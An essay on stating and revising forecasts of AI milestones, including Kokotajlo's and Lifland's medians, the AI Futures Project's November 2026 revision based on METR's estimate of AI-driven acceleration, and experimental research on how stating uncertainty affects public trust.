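Two forecasters can both give a 50% chance that an automated coder will arrive by the end of 2028, even if one expects to change her mind within a month and the other expects to say 50% again next year. A range or chart can show uncertainty about a date, but a yes-or-no question has no range of outcomes to draw, so each forecaster has to say separately how firm her 50% is.

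### Two coins

Suppose a forecaster has a bent coin. She doesn't know which way it leans, so she considers every long-run share of heads from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). She gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss. After that, the probability she gives for heads on the next toss is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. If the first toss lands heads, she gives heads a 2/3, or 67%, chance on the second.

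Another forecaster has an ordinary coin, and his knowledge of it is equivalent to having seen 100 tosses, 50 of them heads. He also starts at 50%. One more head gives him 51 heads in 101 tosses, so he moves to 50.5%. This is a change of half a percentage point, compared with 17 points for her after the same toss.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes pointed out that new evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but always adds to the weight of the argument, his term for the amount of relevant evidence behind it. He found it hard to say how weight should affect decisions. In the 1970s the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure called resiliency, which is 1 minus the largest change in the probability that any item on a list of possible new evidence would cause. If the list contains only one toss, the resiliency is 0.83 for the bent coin and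 0.995 for the ordinary one.

How firm a probability is depends on what new evidence is being considered. Suppose an ordinary coin has already landed and is hidden under a cup. Seeing a thousand other tosses would barely change a forecaster's 50% estimate that it landed heads, but lifting the cup would change it to 0 or 100%. Similarly, an AI forecast may hold steady through a year of public benchmark results and then change completely when the forecaster sees a company's internal data. A forecaster who calls her estimate resilient should therefore say what kind of evidence she has in mind.

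### How much a probability should move

A forecaster who expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now, because whatever makes her expect the move is already evidence. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. For example, if there is a one-in-four chance that next month's news will take her to 60%, and it will otherwise take her to 20%, she should say 30% today, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

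The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) used this rule to work out how much a rational forecaster should revise her probability in total. If she starts at probability p, the squares of all her revisions until the question is answered should add up to p(1 − p) on average.

The proof is short. Each revision averages zero whatever happened before it, so the revisions are uncorrelated, and the average sum of their squares equals the average square of the whole move from start to finish. That move is 1 − p if the event happens, which has probability p, and −p if it doesn't. Its average square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). For 30%, this is 0.21, however the news arrives:

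| How the news arrives | Average sum of squared revisions |
|---|---|
| All at once | 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 |
| A move to 60% or 20%, then the answer | 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21 |
| Steps of 10 points up or down, 21 of them on average | 21 × 0.1² = 0.21 |

A firm 30% and a soft 30% will move by the same total amount on average, but the soft one will move sooner. A statement about resilience should therefore include a date as well as a kind of evidence.

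Augenblick and Rabin turned the formula into a test and applied it to forecasts by individuals, algorithms and markets. Too much movement suggests a forecaster overreacts to news, and too little suggests she ignores it. The Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine look reasonable by this standard. They went from 34% to 45%, then to 70%, and then to 100% when Russia invaded. The squares of these moves add up to 0.16, compared with an expected 0.22, though the smaller moves in between would raise the total. One question can't prove much, because the sum varies a lot from case to case.

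A related rule limits how often a rational forecaster should be badly surprised. Her chance of ever raising a probability from p to a higher value q is at most p/q. For example, no more than one in 20 of her 4% forecasts should ever rise to 80%.

A rational forecaster can revise a probability down more often than up. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving within three years, and its chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, is constant. If the first year passes without it, the chance that it arrives in the remaining two is 21%. A forecaster with this view will usually make a series of small downward revisions, balanced by an occasional jump to 100% when a milestone arrives.

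### An exact number with a separate statement

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis argues against rounding and suggests saying how firm the estimate is instead. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 could add that an hour's thought would probably raise or lower it by a factor of two, or that she thinks its standard error is about 0.1.

The statement about a factor of two would be clearer if it gave the chance of each move. Doubling 0.37 gives 0.74 and halving it gives 0.185, so halving has to be twice as likely as doubling for the average to be 0.37. A reader who takes "up or down" to mean equal chances would calculate an average of 0.46.

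When an organization has spent six months on a forecast, another hour of thought probably won't change the number, but someone with better evidence could still give a very different one. As well as saying how much an extra hour might change its number, the organization should say how much change it would expect from a much longer investigation or from access to private data.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities, including the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley, object to using an exact number. The forecaster with the bent coin has no evidence that favours a uniform prior over many others. Suppose she must choose between a bet that wins $100 if the coin lands heads and one that wins $100.01 if it lands tails. If her probability is exactly 50%, she has to prefer tails, but it seems odd that one cent should decide her choice when she knows nothing about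 the coin.

Walley's alternative uses a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest probabilities they give. In one common version, the range for the chance of heads on the bent coin is 0 to 100% before the first toss, 33% to 100% after one head, and 49% to 51% after 50 heads in 100 tosses. The width of the range shows how much evidence there is, so the forecaster doesn't need to state this separately.

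Ranges can lead to odd decisions, though, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a chance of between 10% and 80%. Someone offers her a bet that loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees her a $5 gain. But the first bet loses $5 on average if the chance is 80%, and the second loses $7.50 on average if it is 10%, so she could justify refusing each in turn. Defenders of ranges answer that she should plan for both bets together, which works only if she knows both are coming.

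Lewis's advice suits most AI forecasts better, because people need a single number to compare with later ones and to use in calculations. The case for a range is stronger when the forecaster has no way of choosing a number inside it, as with extinction. A forecaster who writes "12%, and I could easily be at 5% or 25% in a year" is giving her current estimate and how far new evidence might move it, whereas one who writes "5–25%" is indicating that she has no better estimate today.

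### Official scales for likelihood and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to state both how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgment. They describe likelihood with a fixed set of phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", each with a range of percentages. Their confidence depends on the quantity and quality of their sources and on how well they understand the subject. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

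The rule is hard to follow. In January 2025, the CIA said with "low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. A reader could easily think "low confidence" meant the agency considered a laboratory leak unlikely, which is the opposite of its judgment.

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also uses two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood. It rates confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. It generally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. Having both scales is most useful when confidence varies within a single estimate. In its 2021 report, the panel gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C for the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper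 end. A forecaster could do the same for the arrival date of an AI capability if she has good reasons for ruling out the next year but is guessing about how late it could arrive.

Confidence levels are still a poor substitute for a statement of resilience. Readers can't learn from "medium confidence" how far the estimate might move, or when. The phrase can also mean several things at once. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would respond to new information.

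Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use these distinctions. In one experiment, national security professionals evaluated proposals for high-stakes actions, and each of the three kinds of confidence affected their evaluations differently. In another, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could tell the three kinds apart when making political forecasts. The results are encouraging, but the professionals were judging invented cases in a survey, and a busy minister might still read only the probability.

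How much a probability could change with new information matters most when an official can wait before deciding. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million and would prevent a $400 million loss that has a 30% chance of happening. Acting now is worth $20 million on average. If new evidence won't change the 30%, waiting gains nothing. But suppose next month's evidence has a one-in-four chance of raising it to 60% and will otherwise lower it to 20%. At 60%, the measure would be worth $140 million after its cost, and at 20% the government wouldn't buy it. Waiting is then worth $35 million on average, so it is the better choice if a month's delay costs less than $15 million.

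### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians since 2018

Few AI forecasters have published their changes of mind as carefully as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The AI Futures Project collected their medians up to January 2026, and its later posts continue the record. The dates refer to different milestones, listed in the last column.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
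| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | – | Human-machine intelligence parity |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | – | High-level machine intelligence |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | "Point of no return" |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | AGI for Kokotajlo, "transformative AI" for Lifland |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | As in 2021 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – | AGI |
| November 2023 | 2027 | – | Automation of 99% of remote jobs |
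| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | AGI |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | AGI |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Intelligence explosion for Kokotajlo, AGI for Lifland |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | TED-AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | TED-AI |
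| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated coder |
| August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | SAR |

Kokotajlo's largest jump, from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, is the least reliable. The 2050 date was Lifland's later guess, and the 2030 date refers to when people can no longer prevent a disaster, a point that could come before AGI.

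The rows for 2026 are also easy to misread because Kokotajlo's two dates are for different milestones. December 2030 was his date for TED-AI, while November 2027, given seven months later, was his date for an automated coder, which should come sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and it then moved to November 2027. Lifland's median for the same milestone went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

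In August, the group also decided that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had implied that earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns, though some members had already been assuming there would be none. The new assumption could therefore explain some of the shift towards earlier dates.

Even when a milestone is fixed, its median date can move later just because time passes. If the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year, the median moves a year later with every year that passes without it. This doesn't break the rule that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict their own revisions, because that rule applies to probabilities, not medians. But Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026, which is too much to explain by the passage of time.

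The Metaculus question has the advantage of fixed wording. In 2020, the median forecast of Metaculus users put the first general AI system about 50 years away. By December 2024, the median was 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of AI forecasts. It had moved nearly 40 years earlier in about four years, much as Lifland's forecast did over the same period. But people join and leave Metaculus, so the median can move even if nobody changes their mind.

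### The November 2026 revision

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said its dates had changed little but it felt "somewhat more confident" in them. It had made three estimates of when an automated coder would arrive, one from METR's time horizons, one from how much AI speeds up programmers, and one from AI companies' revenue. The estimates were close together. Kokotajlo said he hadn't calculated the results while choosing his inputs, and he took the agreement as a reason for a little more confidence.

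Less than three months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo made one of their largest revisions. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure fits a pace of 1.9 times the old one, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range for the pace and 2.6 at the top.

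Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the group's most aggressive, had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance in August. When the group reran the AI 2027 scenario through its model, the speed-up arrived in about April 2027, so reality seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario, after recently being behind it. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The group used several methods to estimate the new date:

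| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |

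The earliest date deserves the least weight. It comes from the few runs in which an unusual combination of inputs reproduced the speed-up, and the group now thought the model was wrong. When the group also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave later dates.

The revision also depends heavily on evidence that few people can check. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, a public curve supports the 1.9-fold increase, but much less public evidence supports AI's 80% share or the 1.7. METR calls the 80% a guess. A correction to one number could reverse much of the change, so the new dates may be less firm than the old ones.

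### Poor resilience, good updating or too narrow a distribution

A large revision can be reasonable. Lifland's August forecast gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, according to Lifland and colleagues. He therefore probably gave a SAR about a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose he now puts it at 55%. A rational forecaster who starts at 15% should reach 55% at some point no more than 27% of the time (15/55), so this move would be surprising but not unreasonable. To justify it, the new evidence has to be about seven times as likely if a SAR is coming by the end of 2027 as it is otherwise.

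A good forecaster should change her mind a lot when the news is surprising. So Zvi Mowshowitz is wrong, as a general rule, when he argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, his newsletter post on METR's report, that anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake earlier. His better argument is that the news shouldn't have been surprising. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, and companies had been saying for months that their internal progress was accelerating.

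Forecasters had some reason to discount what Anthropic said about itself, and an independent check can justify a large update. But they could have made part of that update in September. Zvi, who says he had already made most of his own, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The AI Futures Project's record gives a more specific reason to think its distribution was too narrow. In December 2025, the group moved its dates later, largely because it had come to expect less help from AI with AI research before full coding automation. In November 2026, it moved them earlier because AI seemed to be helping much more than it had expected. Its estimate of the same input had been badly off in both directions within a year. A forecaster who has just made a large correction to an input should give it a wide range, so the group's probability of less than 4% for a speed-up of 1.7 looks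 too low.

The group had tried to allow for unknown problems with its model, mostly by making its forecasts later. In August, Lifland moved his date later because the model might contain mistakes, and his colleague Brendan Halstead thought unknown factors should make the median later. Halstead also lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Unknown obstacles usually delay things, and Lifland's similar adjustment in 2025 had seemed to work. But an unknown error can also make a forecast too late, and that seems to have happened in November.

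Agreement between the three methods in August was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because the group ran all three through the same model and the same people chose the inputs. The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views. If three independent estimates each have a typical error of two years, their average has a typical error of about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 1.9 years.

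The November revision looks like a reasonable response to a forecast that had been too narrow. The group's mistake was to suggest in August that its estimate had become firmer. The low resilience wasn't a fault in itself, since a forecast of something this poorly understood should change.

The estimate could still move back. In November, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. He says that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Both findings could be true, because METR looked at well-defined tasks in another company. But someone whose estimate depends on how useful AI is for messy research should expect the two kinds of evidence to keep moving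 it in opposite directions.

### Sentences that state resilience

A useful statement of resilience says what would change the estimate, by how much and by when. The possible moves also have to average out to today's estimate. These are some examples:

| Situation | Wording |
|---|---|
| Important evidence is coming soon | "I give a 30% chance that an automated coder arrives by the end of 2028. There's a one-in-four chance that test results over the next six months will take me to about 60%. Otherwise, I expect to fall to about 20%." |
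| One number supports most of the forecast | "My median for a SAR is late 2027. If AI turns out to be speeding up progress by 1.2 times instead of 1.7, I'd move it to 2029. I expect to know by July." |
| The estimate is firm | "I give a 50% chance, based on hundreds of similar cases, and I'd be surprised to move by more than two points this year." |
| No evidence is likely | "I give a 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. I don't expect to move much before 2030, but only because I can't think of anything that would test the number before then." |

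The last wording prevents the common mistake of assuming that a steady probability is a firm one. A probability can stay the same for years because it rests on a lot of evidence or because no relevant evidence has appeared, and someone who sees only a steady p(doom) can't tell which.

A forecaster who can't say what would change her forecast can still report how much it has changed before. According to Infobae, METR did this in its report on Anthropic. It saw no major obstacles to faster progress over the next 12 months, but warned that its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Lifland could give numbers. Between January 2024 and April 2026, he updated his AGI median seven times, counting one update that left it almost unchanged, and moved it by an average of nearly two years each time. Adding "this date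 has typically moved by about two years every four months" to his forecast would have prepared readers for 2026 better than any confidence level.

### Publishing a revision

A revision should give the old and new figures for the same milestone under the same conditions. The November post does this for the SAR by repeating Kokotajlo's August forecast of a 50% chance before 2029. If the milestone has changed, the forecaster can also give her current estimate for the old one. She should also give the probability of arrival by a fixed year in both versions.

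Readers also need to know how much each cause contributed. In April, the group listed its reasons for moving to earlier dates, including a cut in Lifland's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. But the list doesn't show how many months each reason accounts for. A forecaster can find out by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. She might write: "My median has moved from mid-2031 to the end of 2029. New test results account for about a year of this, and fixing a bug accounts for the other six months. The milestone and the assumption of no slowdown haven't changed."

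A forecaster should write down her reasons when she changes an estimate. Lifland writes that he forgot exactly why his median moved from 2050 to 2038. He also forgot why it moved to 2035, though he thinks it was partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Readers would want to know that the people around him may have influenced his forecast.

After a revision, the old forecast should stay online with a dated note at the top. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the original AI 2027 forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive, has notes from May and December 2025 that direct readers to the changes. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote in May that the corrections "noticeably but not greatly" lengthened Lifland's timelines, but two dates would have been clearer. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) shows a revision more clearly. Its February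 estimate was that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. When more data raised this to about 75%, Lifland and Kokotajlo left the original figure in place and put the new one directly below it, marked July 2026.

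## What disclosing uncertainty does to trust

Eli Lifland considered putting a prominent warning on the AI 2027 forecast but feared that it would make readers dismiss the forecast. Many experts share his fear about such warnings. The US National Academies warned in a 2017 report, quoted by van der Bles and colleagues, that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty".

When a forecaster admits uncertainty, readers may trust the number less. This is often right, because a date that could be off by decades deserves less trust. They may also trust the forecaster less, which would punish her for being honest. Most recent experiments measure these two kinds of trust separately.

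### Ranges and bare statements

In the first of four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a figure, such as an estimated 2,226 tigers. Others also saw a range, from 1,945 to 2,491. A third group read the figure and a sentence explaining that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how trustworthy they found the number and the report's writers on seven-point scales.

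Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues used the same three versions early in the Covid pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and one version included a range of 10% to 34%. They then gave 2,309 people in the UK either the past week's average number of daily deaths (555) or a projection for the coming week (591).

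The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to people who saw only the figure. The first two rows combine all four online experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, which had 4,249 participants.

| Experiments | Added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four on official and scientific figures | Range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
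| | Bare statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Covid hospital care, 12 countries | Range | −0.11 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| | Bare statement | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Covid deaths, UK | Range | +0.07 (not significant) | No significant effect |
| | Bare statement | −0.25 | No significant effect |

A drop of 0.15 is very small. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the reader who had seen the range would be the more trusting of the two about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no drop. For a drop of 0.55, the figure would be about 35%.

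Saying only that a figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" probably does more harm because readers have to imagine how large the error could be. The phrase might mean 1% or 50%. When van der Bles and colleagues used the weakest hedges, adding only the word "estimated" or "around", trust didn't fall, but readers didn't notice that the figure was uncertain.

The way a range is written can also affect trust. In one experiment, 1,200 people read an article about a fall in unemployment. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure of 116,000 didn't significantly reduce trust in the number. Trust did drop when the article gave the range without the central figure, or wrote it as "±99,000". The ± format didn't significantly reduce trust in a later experiment on migration, so the evidence against it is weak.

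Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of a real article, in which unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 readers who answered a short survey thought the figure was slightly more uncertain when it had a range, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers had chosen to take part and about three-quarters were men, so they may not represent the wider public.

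People thought the projected number of deaths was more uncertain than the current number even when neither came with a range, which suggests they already expect forecasts to be uncertain. They trusted both figures about equally. People who saw a range didn't rate either figure as more uncertain than people who saw none did. This weakens the test, because the ranges may have done no harm to trust partly because readers paid little attention to them.

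### Evidence that uncertainty costs trust

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. According to Kerr and colleagues, people who saw projected Covid deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Kreps and Kriner thought a range might be more honest but would erode public confidence.

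The American researchers asked about trust in scientists in general, at a time when Americans were arguing about the pandemic along party lines. In the British study, Kerr and colleagues asked about trust in the people who had produced the number. Either the broader question or the political climate could explain the conflicting results. The American result is a good reason not to promise forecasters that they can give ranges without losing trust.

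Older research points the same way. People tend to assume that confident speakers know more, which psychologists call the "confidence heuristic". *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reviews studies in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily check who had been right.

But a confident adviser may both sound surer of herself and give a more definite forecast than an unconfident one. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event and then judged it or chose between advisers. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was "more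 likely" than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser who gave uncertain advice.

Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, in which people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". This resembles the penalty for bare statements of uncertainty, which also admit doubt without giving its size.

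A forecaster can be confident about an uncertain forecast. "I'm not sure when it will arrive" describes her state of mind, and listeners may take it as a sign of ignorance. "There's a 30% chance that it arrives by 2030" describes the event. Teigen similarly distinguishes "I am uncertain", which attributes the uncertainty to the speaker, from "it is uncertain", which attributes it to the world.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people act on uncertain advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted sports results, Covid deaths or other people's preferences. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser, and could earn money for accuracy. In one study of American football, half of the 3,842 participants read only the model's best prediction for a game, for example 45 points. The other half also read that there was a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points.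 Participants chose the model's forecast over their own 30.4% of the time without the range and 33.1% with it.

Showing a range increased the influence of the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. The increase was typically only about three percentage points, but the range didn't discourage people from using the advice. In the study of Covid deaths, people moved 48% of the way towards the model's forecast when they saw only its best estimate, and 52% when they also saw a 95% interval.

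Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. People who know the future is uncertain may not believe an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen. A range also lets people check their own guess, and someone whose guess is outside it may defer to the adviser.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation was fairly certain. Reflective readers seem to consider how much anyone could know, as the estate agents did when they thought less of sellers who set overly precise prices. A forecaster who sounds certain about AI may impress a general audience but seem less expert to the readers best able to judge her work.

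### When the experts disagree

The type of uncertainty matters more than whether a forecaster admits it. Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 48 experiments by type of uncertainty in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. Most of the harmful effects came from disagreement among scientists, which never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. In their earlier experiment with 2,247 Americans, describing findings on climate change, food labelling or machinery hazards as uncertain usually made no significant difference, though disagreement occasionally had small negative effects.

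A newer meta-analysis of 43 articles, with almost 63,000 participants, complicates this (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*).

| What the message admits | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in scientific knowledge | +0.09 | Not significant |
| Disagreement among experts | Not significant | −0.12 |
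| Limits of measurement, such as error ranges | Not significant | −0.15 |

"Attitudes" here means how favourably people felt about the subject of the message. The last row seems to contradict Gustafson and Rice, but Guo and colleagues grouped numerical ranges with bare statements that an estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower". The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that the two have quite different effects, so the average may make ranges look more harmful than they are. It is also reasonable for people to support a new technology slightly less when they learn that the evidence for it is imprecise.

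All of these effects are small, and researchers don't measure them in a standard way. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026), a review of 58 studies, lists 68 different measures of uncertainty. Differences of a tenth of a standard deviation between studies could easily come from the wording of the questions.

A 2019 experiment by Lauren Howe and colleagues is more worrying for AI forecasters. They gave a national sample of Americans scientists' predictions about sea-level rise. Adding a best case and a worst case increased trust in the scientists, but the gain disappeared when the scientists also acknowledged that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. An honest AI forecast nearly always needs a similar admission, because its range can't cover every way the model might be wrong.

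### After a forecast fails or changes

Most of these experiments end before anyone learns whether the forecast was right. This favours confident forecasters, whose risk comes later.

In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people judged the credibility of two witnesses in an imaginary trial. They initially found the witness who was confident about everything more credible than the one who was unsure of a minor detail. After learning that both witnesses had got that detail wrong, they found the confident witness less credible than the other, because the other had known which part of her memory to doubt.

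Weather forecasts provide a closer parallel, since the same forecaster is right and wrong many times. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) asked people to act as the manager of a road maintenance company and decide each night whether to pay for salting the roads. Some saw only the forecast overnight low, while others also saw the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. When Joslyn and LeClerc made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only temperatures became reluctant to act on them. Seeing the probability reduced this effect, presumably because a forecast of a 40% chance of freezing doesn't look like a mistake when the night turns out warm.

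Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well Covid vaccines worked, worded in either certain or uncertain terms, and then gave them information that conflicted with it. Trust in the government fell about 0.34 standard deviations further among those who had read the certain version. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further.

As a rough calculation, suppose that leaving out a range raises trust in a source by 0.03 standard deviations at first, as in the first row of the table of experiments, but lowers it by an extra 0.34 if later information contradicts the forecast. Leaving out the range then increases trust on average only if the chance of contradiction is below 0.03/0.34, or about 9%. If the alternative is a bare statement of uncertainty, which lowers trust by 0.21, the threshold rises to 62%. In the earlier lognormal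 example, a forecaster who named her most likely year had an 87% chance of being wrong, well above either threshold. These figures come from different countries and topics, so the calculation shows only that a moderate loss of trust later can easily outweigh a small gain now.

Kreps and Kriner found some evidence for this. Playing down the uncertainty in Covid projections could raise support in the short term, but later reversals could shrink that gain or even reduce trust in science. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about false certainty as well as about ranges.

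An AI forecaster may have to revise a date many times before anyone can say whether it was right. Burgeno and Joslyn studied how revisions affect trust by asking people to decide whether to close schools, based on snow forecasts that changed as the storm approached. In their 2020 experiments, inconsistent forecasts reduced trust, but inaccurate ones reduced it more. A forecaster who sticks to an old number to look consistent is therefore putting consistency ahead of accuracy, which matters more to trust. In a 2023 experiment, however, inconsistency increased trust. Burgeno and Joslyn suggested that the changes had alerted people to the uncertainty and made them more cautious.

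Warning people in advance that an estimate may be revised seems safe. Kerr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read an estimate of UK economic output, with or without a note that it was likely to change as more information became available. The note had no effect on trust in the source. A warning such as "this date has typically moved by about two years every four months" is more alarming than a standard note about economic output, but it also gives the typical size of the revisions, which a bare warning doesn't.

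### How far the results apply to AI forecasts

Official statisticians use established methods, and people who read about unemployment usually have no reason to suspect them. The BBC's readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7 on average. An AI forecaster may work for a company that profits from excitement about AI or for a group that campaigns against AI, and much of her audience will never have heard of her.

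Ranges don't seem to backfire when the subject is contested, at least in two experiments that looked at this. Before the migration experiment, van der Bles and colleagues asked people how they felt about immigration. Those with negative views trusted the figures less, but a range didn't put them off any more than it did other readers. In Gaertig and Simmons's study of Covid deaths, people who leaned towards Donald Trump followed the model less than those who leaned towards Joe Biden, but the range had a similar effect on both groups.

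Giving a range made people more willing to follow advice whether or not they saw a track record. In three of their sports studies, Gaertig and Simmons showed some people how the model or adviser had done on earlier games. In two of the three, seeing the record made people less willing to follow the advice, probably because it showed them the errors, but it didn't change the effect of the range in any of the three. The range also helped in the study of Covid deaths, where nobody saw a record.

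Disagreement among experts is a bigger obstacle to trust. People who follow the debate about p(doom) regularly hear one expert give a figure a hundred times higher than another's, which rarely happens to readers of an unemployment report. A forecaster who publishes a careful range may still lose trust because of this disagreement. She can't end it by rewording her forecast, but she can give readers a reason for it other than incompetence, for example that most forecasters accept the same test results but expect different delays before AI can do messy work.

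AI forecasts also take longer to check than weather forecasts. Someone who salts roads learns by morning whether the forecast was right, while someone who reads that AGI will arrive in 2040 may wait 14 years. Research on the confidence heuristic suggests that overconfident advisers do best when nobody can check them, so forecasters may gain less from honesty in long-range AI forecasts than in weather forecasts. They can shorten the wait by publishing predictions about the next six or 12 months alongside the distant date.

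The results probably apply best to measurements and short-range forecasts, such as a time horizon or next year's revenue, which resemble the figures in the experiments. They are a weaker guide to arrival dates and weakest for extinction, where a forecaster might say "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%". That is a range around a probability, while nearly all of these experiments put a range around a quantity, such as a number of deaths. Readers could take it as an admission that the forecaster has no idea, which is nearly true.

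### Deserving trust

Kerr and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a property of the communicator, from trust, which the audience gives. An experiment can show which wording makes people trust a forecaster, but not whether the forecaster is trustworthy.

Gaertig and Simmons's baseball studies show that adding a range can make people more likely to follow even worthless advice. In one study, a human adviser predicted the number of hits in each game, but the predictions were random numbers. People chose them over their own predictions 31.1% of the time when they came alone, and 35.4% of the time when they came with a 90% range. In a later study with both good and random advice, people were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the good advice, so they could partly tell the difference, but the range had about the same effect on both. A forecaster who has no idea when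 AGI will arrive could therefore gain influence by inventing an interval.

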